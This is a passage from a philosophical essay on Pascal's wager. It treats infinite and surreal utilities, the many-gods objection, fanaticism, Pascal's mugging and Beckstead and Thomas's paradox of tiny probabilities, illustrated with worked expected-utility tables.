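If Z is worth 0, A 30 and B 60, a ½ chance of B, with Z otherwise, is exactly as good as A. Bartha uses probabilities of this kind to define relative utility for infinite goods too. B has infinite utility relative to A if every positive chance of B, with Z otherwise, is at least as good as A. The definition refers only to choices between gambles and needs no infinite numbers.

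Bartha proves that the remaining axioms determine a unique relative utility, and that a gamble's relative utility equals its expected relative utility. His rule is to maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome. The best outcome in the wager is salvation, which is worth 1 relative to itself. Every earthly outcome is worth 0 relative to salvation. Wagering outright therefore scores 0.1, the coin toss 0.05, the ticket 0.0000001 and wagering against God 0. If utilities are instead measured relative to a happy worldly life, salvation is worth ∞ and the first three options tie again.

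Both theories meet Sorensen's demand, because both derive the preference for better chances from general conditions on preference. Surreal utilities are more precise than Bartha's rule, which gives a half chance of salvation a score of ½ whether the loser gets a dollar or nothing, even though his axioms favour the gamble with the dollar. He accepts that the best option must have the top score, but that worse options can share it.

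Neither theory gives anyone a reason to value salvation infinitely. As Bartha admits, anyone who does already prefers any chance of salvation to any earthly good. His theory shows that this preference is coherent, but the argument has no force for someone who doesn't share it.

### A reward that nothing can improve

Hájek grants that surreal utilities make the wager valid, but objects that they change the reward. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity "adds nothing to it" and that the winner gains everything. Hájek takes him to mean that salvation is the best thing possible. A reward of ω can't be the best, because ω + 1 is better, and ω² exceeds ω by the same factor as ω exceeds 1.

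Pascal needs a reward that no addition can improve but that loses value when it becomes less likely. If salvation is worth ∞, nothing can improve it, but a 50% chance of it is worth as much as certainty. If it is worth ω, a 50% chance is worth less, but greater rewards are conceivable. Ordinary arithmetic seems to rule out a reward S that meets both conditions, because subtracting S from both sides of S + 1 = S gives 1 = 0. Perhaps people are unable to enjoy anything beyond ω. Hájek answers that God could have given them a greater capacity for enjoyment.

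Bartha replies that the dilemma affects only theories that give salvation a single number. On his approach, salvation is infinitely better than any earthly good, and a half chance of it is worth half as much. Since salvation has no fixed value such as ω, nobody can ask why God didn't offer ω + 1. Someone could still ask why no outcome is infinitely better than salvation. Bartha answers that his theory allows for such an outcome but doesn't imply that there is one. Defenders of surreal utilities can say much the same. Hájek and Jackson credit Sylvia Wenmackers with the point that a larger number can exist without any reward corresponding to it.

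Hájek later found another way to keep salvation as the best possible outcome, by giving damnation a utility of −∞. If salvation has the highest finite utility, for instance, a coin toss that risks damnation is worth −∞, and only wagering outright avoids this. But all the options tie again if people who wager for God might lapse, because then every option is worth −∞. Hájek and Jackson also think this version conflicts with Pascal's view that God's justice to the damned is "less vast" than his mercy.

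Jackson and Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. They regard the dilemma as a problem for Pascal's theology and care more about whether infinite rewards should guide decisions. They treat heaven as a finite amount of happiness per year and compare options over longer and longer periods. Suppose heaven is worth 10 units a year, with the other figures as before.

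| Years in heaven | Wager outright | Coin toss | One-in-a-million ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | about 900 |
| 10,000 | 9,100 | 5,000 | about 900 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,100 | 500,000 | about 901 |

Wagering outright pulls ahead after 1,800 years and stays ahead. In the limit, the coin toss is worth half as much and the ticket a millionth as much. The method gives no answer for a heaven whose happiness varies without any pattern. Jackson and Rogers present it as an illustration and don't derive it from conditions on preference, so it can't be used to answer Sorensen in the way the representation theorems can.

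They are right, though, about which claim to give up. Preferring a .99 chance of heaven to a .01 chance is close to a minimum requirement for wanting to go there. Whether God could have offered something even better doesn't matter to a person choosing between the rewards they think they might receive.

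## Rival gods and tiny chances of an infinite prize

Pascal's table contains only one god. The many-gods objection, which Chen and Rubio trace to Diderot in 1746, is that rival gods also offer rewards, which leaves no reason to wager for one god over another.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.04 to god A and 0.01 to god B, each of whom saves only his own worshippers. This person gives 0.005 to a god who saves only unbelievers, and the remaining 0.945 to there being no god. Without salvation, a religious life is worth −1,000 to them and a worldly life 1,000.

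| Option | Chance of salvation | Expected utility if salvation is worth ∞ | Expected utility if salvation is worth ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worship god A | 0.04 | ∞ | 0.04ω − 960 |
| Worship god B | 0.01 | ∞ | 0.01ω − 990 |
| Worship no god | 0.005 | ∞ | 0.005ω + 995 |

If salvation is worth ∞, all three options have the same expected utility, although worshipping god A is eight times as likely to bring salvation as worshipping no god. If each god also damns everyone he doesn't save, and damnation is worth −∞, every option's expected utility contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

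With surreal utilities, a smaller chance of ω is worth less, so worshipping god A is best. Adding a damnation worth −ω doesn't change the order, since the infinite parts become 0.025ω for god A, −0.035ω for god B and −0.045ω for no god. But the best choice now depends on the person's probabilities. Someone who gave 0.005 to god A and 0.04 to the god who saves unbelievers should worship no god. This is why Chen and Rubio deny that the wager gives everyone a compelling reason to be religious.

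A large finite reward gives the same ranking. With the figures above, worshipping god A beats worshipping no god once salvation is worth more than about 56,000. Chen and Rubio accept that the two approaches are similar, but they describe a person, Theresa, whom only surreal utilities can represent. She gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, and values every extra dollar equally, yet no amount of money would persuade her to switch to Ra. If salvation had a finite utility U for her, switching would lower her expected utility by 0.2U, and enough money would make up for that.

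### A god who saves everyone

Now suppose the person moves a probability of 0.1 from "no god" to a god who saves everyone. The table adds a fourth option, worshipping an invented god to whom the person gives zero probability. None of the other three gods rewards this.

| Option | Before, with ∞ | After, with ∞ | Before, with ω | After, with ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship god A | ∞ | ∞ | 0.04ω − 960 | 0.14ω − 860 |
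| Worship god B | ∞ | ∞ | 0.01ω − 990 | 0.11ω − 890 |
| Worship no god | ∞ | ∞ | 0.005ω + 995 | 0.105ω + 895 |
| Worship an invented god | −1,000 | ∞ | −1,000 | 0.1ω − 900 |

With ∞, adding the generous god moves worshipping the invented god from the worst option to a tie for the best. With surreal utilities, the generous god adds 0.1ω to every option, so the ranking stays the same. The finite terms matter only if the generous god is the only god the person takes seriously, because the infinite parts are then equal and the worldly life ranks highest.

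Golding thinks the most worrying rival for Pascal is a god who saves everyone. Surreal utilities deal with this god, but not with the possibility that god A himself forgives unbelievers. Suppose that, if god A exists, there is a 0.9 chance he would do so. In the original example, worshipping no god then has an infinite part of 0.005ω + (0.9 × 0.04ω), or 0.041ω, slightly more than the 0.04ω from worshipping god A. The wager therefore needs an account of how much belief improves a person's chances of salvation.

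But universal salvation doesn't always make the choice of religion irrelevant. Jackson and Rogers point out that heaven might have levels, with ten units of happiness a day in one and twelve in another. A person would then have reason to aim for the higher level.

### Simplicity and merely possible gods

Schlesinger replies to the many-gods objection that we should choose the most probable god. He argues that the God of a major religion is simpler than a god with strange preferences, and therefore more probable before we look at the evidence. This might justify lowering the 0.005 probability assigned to the god who saves only unbelievers. But when the payoff is ∞, any positive probability produces the same tie, so Schlesinger also needs his tie-breaking rule. His simplicity argument also doesn't help us choose between gods A and B if both belong to major religions. Golding objects that Schlesinger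 has not shown that a god who saves everyone is less simple than one who saves only the devout. If anything, a god who sets no conditions seems simpler.

Jordan denies that every possible god deserves a positive probability. He thinks a person can assign zero probability to a "cooked-up" theology, which has nothing in its favour except that it is logically possible. He compares this with Jones, who can reasonably be certain of having had parents even though it is logically possible to have had none. Jordan admits that a bookmaker could exploit such certainty by offering a series of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. He accepts this risk because the bookmaker would have to be nearly omniscient.

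In the example, this reply removes the god who saves only unbelievers. Worshipping no god is then worth 1,000, while worshipping A or B is worth ∞. Jordan grants that the gods of several actual religions have some probability, so he draws only the "ecumenical" conclusion that a person should be a theist of some kind.

The ecumenical wager fails if there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a god who saves everyone, because unbelief then has infinite expected utility again. Jordan answers that most people see no reason to think atheism or agnosticism could bring an infinite reward. Golding replies that most people who give the God of monotheism some probability think of him as perfectly good, so they would also accept that he might save some unbelievers. Golding has the stronger argument, because a merciful god is not a contrived possibility, and the open-minded unbelievers whom Pascal wants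 to persuade are especially likely to take him seriously.

Jordan's later proposal of a finite reward works better, because an improbable god then has only a small effect on the calculation, even if we don't set its probability to zero.

A critic could still invent endless gods, each rewarding something different. Jackson and Rogers reply that every decision involves endless possibilities, and decision theorists always leave some out. But leaving out a remote possibility is usually harmless because it barely changes expected utility, whereas a remote god can change it infinitely. With surreal utilities and equal rewards, the omitted gods can't change which option is best if their combined probability is less than the gap in probability between the top two options, which is 0.03 in the original example.

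### When the likeliest god is not the best choice

Choosing the most likely god works only when the gods' rewards and punishments are similar. Jackson and Rogers imagine Peter, who is choosing among eight simplified worldviews. He gives atheism a probability of 0.5, universalism 0.2, and 0.1 each to versions of Plato's view and Buddhism with long but finite afterlives. He gives Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam 0.03 each and Christianity 0.01.

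Atheism is best for Peter over 100 years, Buddhism is best over 100 trillion years, and Islam is best in the limit. Islam beats Mormonism and Hinduism because Jackson and Rogers give it a hell twice as painful as the hells of the other two. Universalism is the most likely view with an endless reward, but it doesn't affect the ranking. Peter gets that reward whatever he believes, so it adds two units a year to every option.

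Jealous gods can even make unbelief the best choice. Jackson and Rogers name this objection after Homer Simpson, who worried that churchgoers might be making the wrong god "madder and madder". Suppose gods A and B each give the other's worshippers an afterlife worth −10ω but leave unbelievers alone. The infinite part of worshipping god A is then 0.04ω − 0.1ω, or −0.06ω. For worshipping god B it is −0.39ω, and for worshipping no god it is still 0.005ω.

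A god's greater reward can also outweigh his lower probability. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, a person gives Zeus a probability of 0.5 and Apollo only 0.1, but Apollo's reward for atheists is infinitely greater than Zeus's reward for his followers. Atheism is then the best choice, and would be even if Apollo's probability were one in a trillion. Chen and Rubio have to make his probability infinitesimal to reverse the result.

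### From the wager to fanaticism

Salvation outweighs finite goods in the same way that Apollo's reward outweighs Zeus's. Suppose someone must choose between a sure good worth a billion and a one-in-10^100 chance of salvation. If salvation is worth ω, the chance is worth ω/10^100, which is more than any finite number. Ranking infinite prospects by probability helps in choosing between two chances of salvation, but it never justifies giving up both for something finite. Bartha's relative utilities have the same consequence, since every finite good is worth 0 relative to salvation.

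Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives a moral version of the problem. A donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to speculative research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. If the donor maximizes expected value and puts no limit on the value of additional lives, the research is better even when its chance of success is one in 10^100. This would be true even if the charity could save a billion people.

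Wilkinson defines fanaticism using only finite prizes, as the view that for any sure finite good and any positive probability, some finite prize is great enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. This view extends naturally to infinite prizes. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, and salvation is better than that prize, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of salvation should also be better than the sure good.

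The reverse doesn't follow. Someone could think earthly goods have limited value but salvation has infinite value. That person would accept Pascal's wager while refusing some long shots at finite prizes, however large.

No published account of Sorensen's chapter mentions fanaticism, so the chapter's bearing on this debate is an inference. A theory could answer his plea for infinite utility by ranking infinite prospects by probability, but any ordinary chance of salvation would still outweigh every finite good. Anyone who takes up the plea has to accept this result or find a way to block it.

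### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Hájek and Jackson retell a later version by Nick Bostrom. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is one in 10 quadrillion. Handing over the wallet therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands it over.

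Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, explains how this differs from the wager. If a single outcome has infinite utility, any positive real chance of it outweighs any finite good, so greater doubt makes no difference unless the probability becomes zero or infinitesimal. If utilities are finite but have no upper limit, a smaller chance needs a larger prize to outweigh the same good. Pascal can then resist an offer by becoming more doubtful. If he lowers his probability to one in 100 quintillion (10^20), the same offer is worth only 0.01 days. The mugger has to promise more, and the new offer works only if Pascal's probability doesn't fall as fast as the promise grows.

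In a reply reported by Hájek and Jackson, Hiller and Hasan point out that for every such mugger there could be another who rewards people for refusing. This second mugger resembles the god who saves only unbelievers, and the reply works if the two muggers are equally likely. But if Pascal thinks the second is 90% as likely as the first, paying still has a net expected value of 10 days, ten times what the wallet is worth.

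### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to find a theory that supports Pascal keeping his wallet. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 0.999 chance of ten years, then to exchange that for one with a 0.999² chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

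Every trade seems good, but exchanging the first ticket for the last seems terrible. Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to prefer the last ticket, and their notion of recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. They call it timid to refuse one of the trades, because then even an enormous increase in the prize isn't worth a tiny loss of probability. The remaining possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which violates transitivity.

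An upper limit on utility gives someone a reason to stop trading a better chance of success for more happy years. Suppose no number of happy years can have a utility above 100, and 1,000 years have a utility of 99.95. Ten times as many years would add at most 0.05, while a 0.1% lower chance of success would lower expected utility by about 0.1, so the person should keep the ticket for 1,000 years.

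The limit has to apply to salvation too if it is to block the infinite version of fanaticism. If nothing can be worth more than a million, a one-in-10^100 chance of heaven is worth at most 10^−94. Such a limit amounts to banning infinite utility, as McClennen wanted, and gives up what Golding says Sorensen was asking for. It doesn't necessarily defeat the wager, since a 0.04 chance of a reward worth a million is still worth 40,000.

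Goodsell repeats Vann McGee's argument against such a limit on utility. Suppose n happy lives, for some large n, have almost as much utility as the limit allows. A fair coin decides between a world with a single happy person and a world where 100n people are born but all except n die painlessly as babies. Before the toss, someone can arrange either for the solitary person to get a chocolate bar if the first world comes about, or for all the babies to survive if the second does. Because n lives are already so close to the limit, the chocolate bar adds more utility than the other 99n lives. Goodsell finds this ridiculous, and it is hard to disagree.

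A limit on the total value of the world also makes distant events matter. The more happy lives there have already been, the closer the total is to the limit and the less another life adds. Whether a risky plan to save lives is worthwhile could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson uses a similar argument, based on Derek Parfit's Egyptology objection, against rejecting fanaticism in general.

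Nicholas Smith and Monton propose treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Suppose the dying person ignores every chance below one in a million. The first 13,808 trades then look good, but the next lowers the probability to just below the threshold, so the person treats the new ticket as worthless. They would accept a ticket that is almost certain to fail, then refuse one offering ten times as many years because its chance of success is 0.1% lower.

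Wilkinson adds that Smith's preferred version sets the threshold below the least likely outcome whenever a gamble has finitely many outcomes. Every prize in such a gamble still counts, so that version doesn't rule out fanaticism. Hájek and Jackson also report Petra Kosonen's argument that ignoring small probabilities exposes a person to money pumps, which are series of bets that guarantee a loss.

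Some tiny chances also seem worth taking. Hájek and Jackson describe a case by Kaczmarek in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of people and will release it in exchange for a wallet if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying the warlord seems more reasonable than paying the mugger, even though snow is extremely unlikely, so a single threshold may not separate the two cases. A threshold that excludes the mugger also does not help someone who gives god A a probability of 0.04.

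Wilkinson argues that accepting fanaticism is better than any of these alternatives, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the intuition against paying the mugger, but they also cast some doubt on the intuition that each of the devil's trades is good, which depends on treating a 0.1% loss of probability as unimportant.

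Someone who accepts fanaticism also has to deal with gambles like the St. Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles in such cases, even for people who don't maximize expected utility. Goodsell shows that a largely orthodox decision theory with unbounded utility can be consistent, though it has surprising results.

Fanaticism may be hard to avoid even for people who think it is probably false. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which theory of value is correct and uses expected utility to weigh the theories. They argue that if this person gives any probability at all to a reckless theory, their choices must be reckless too.
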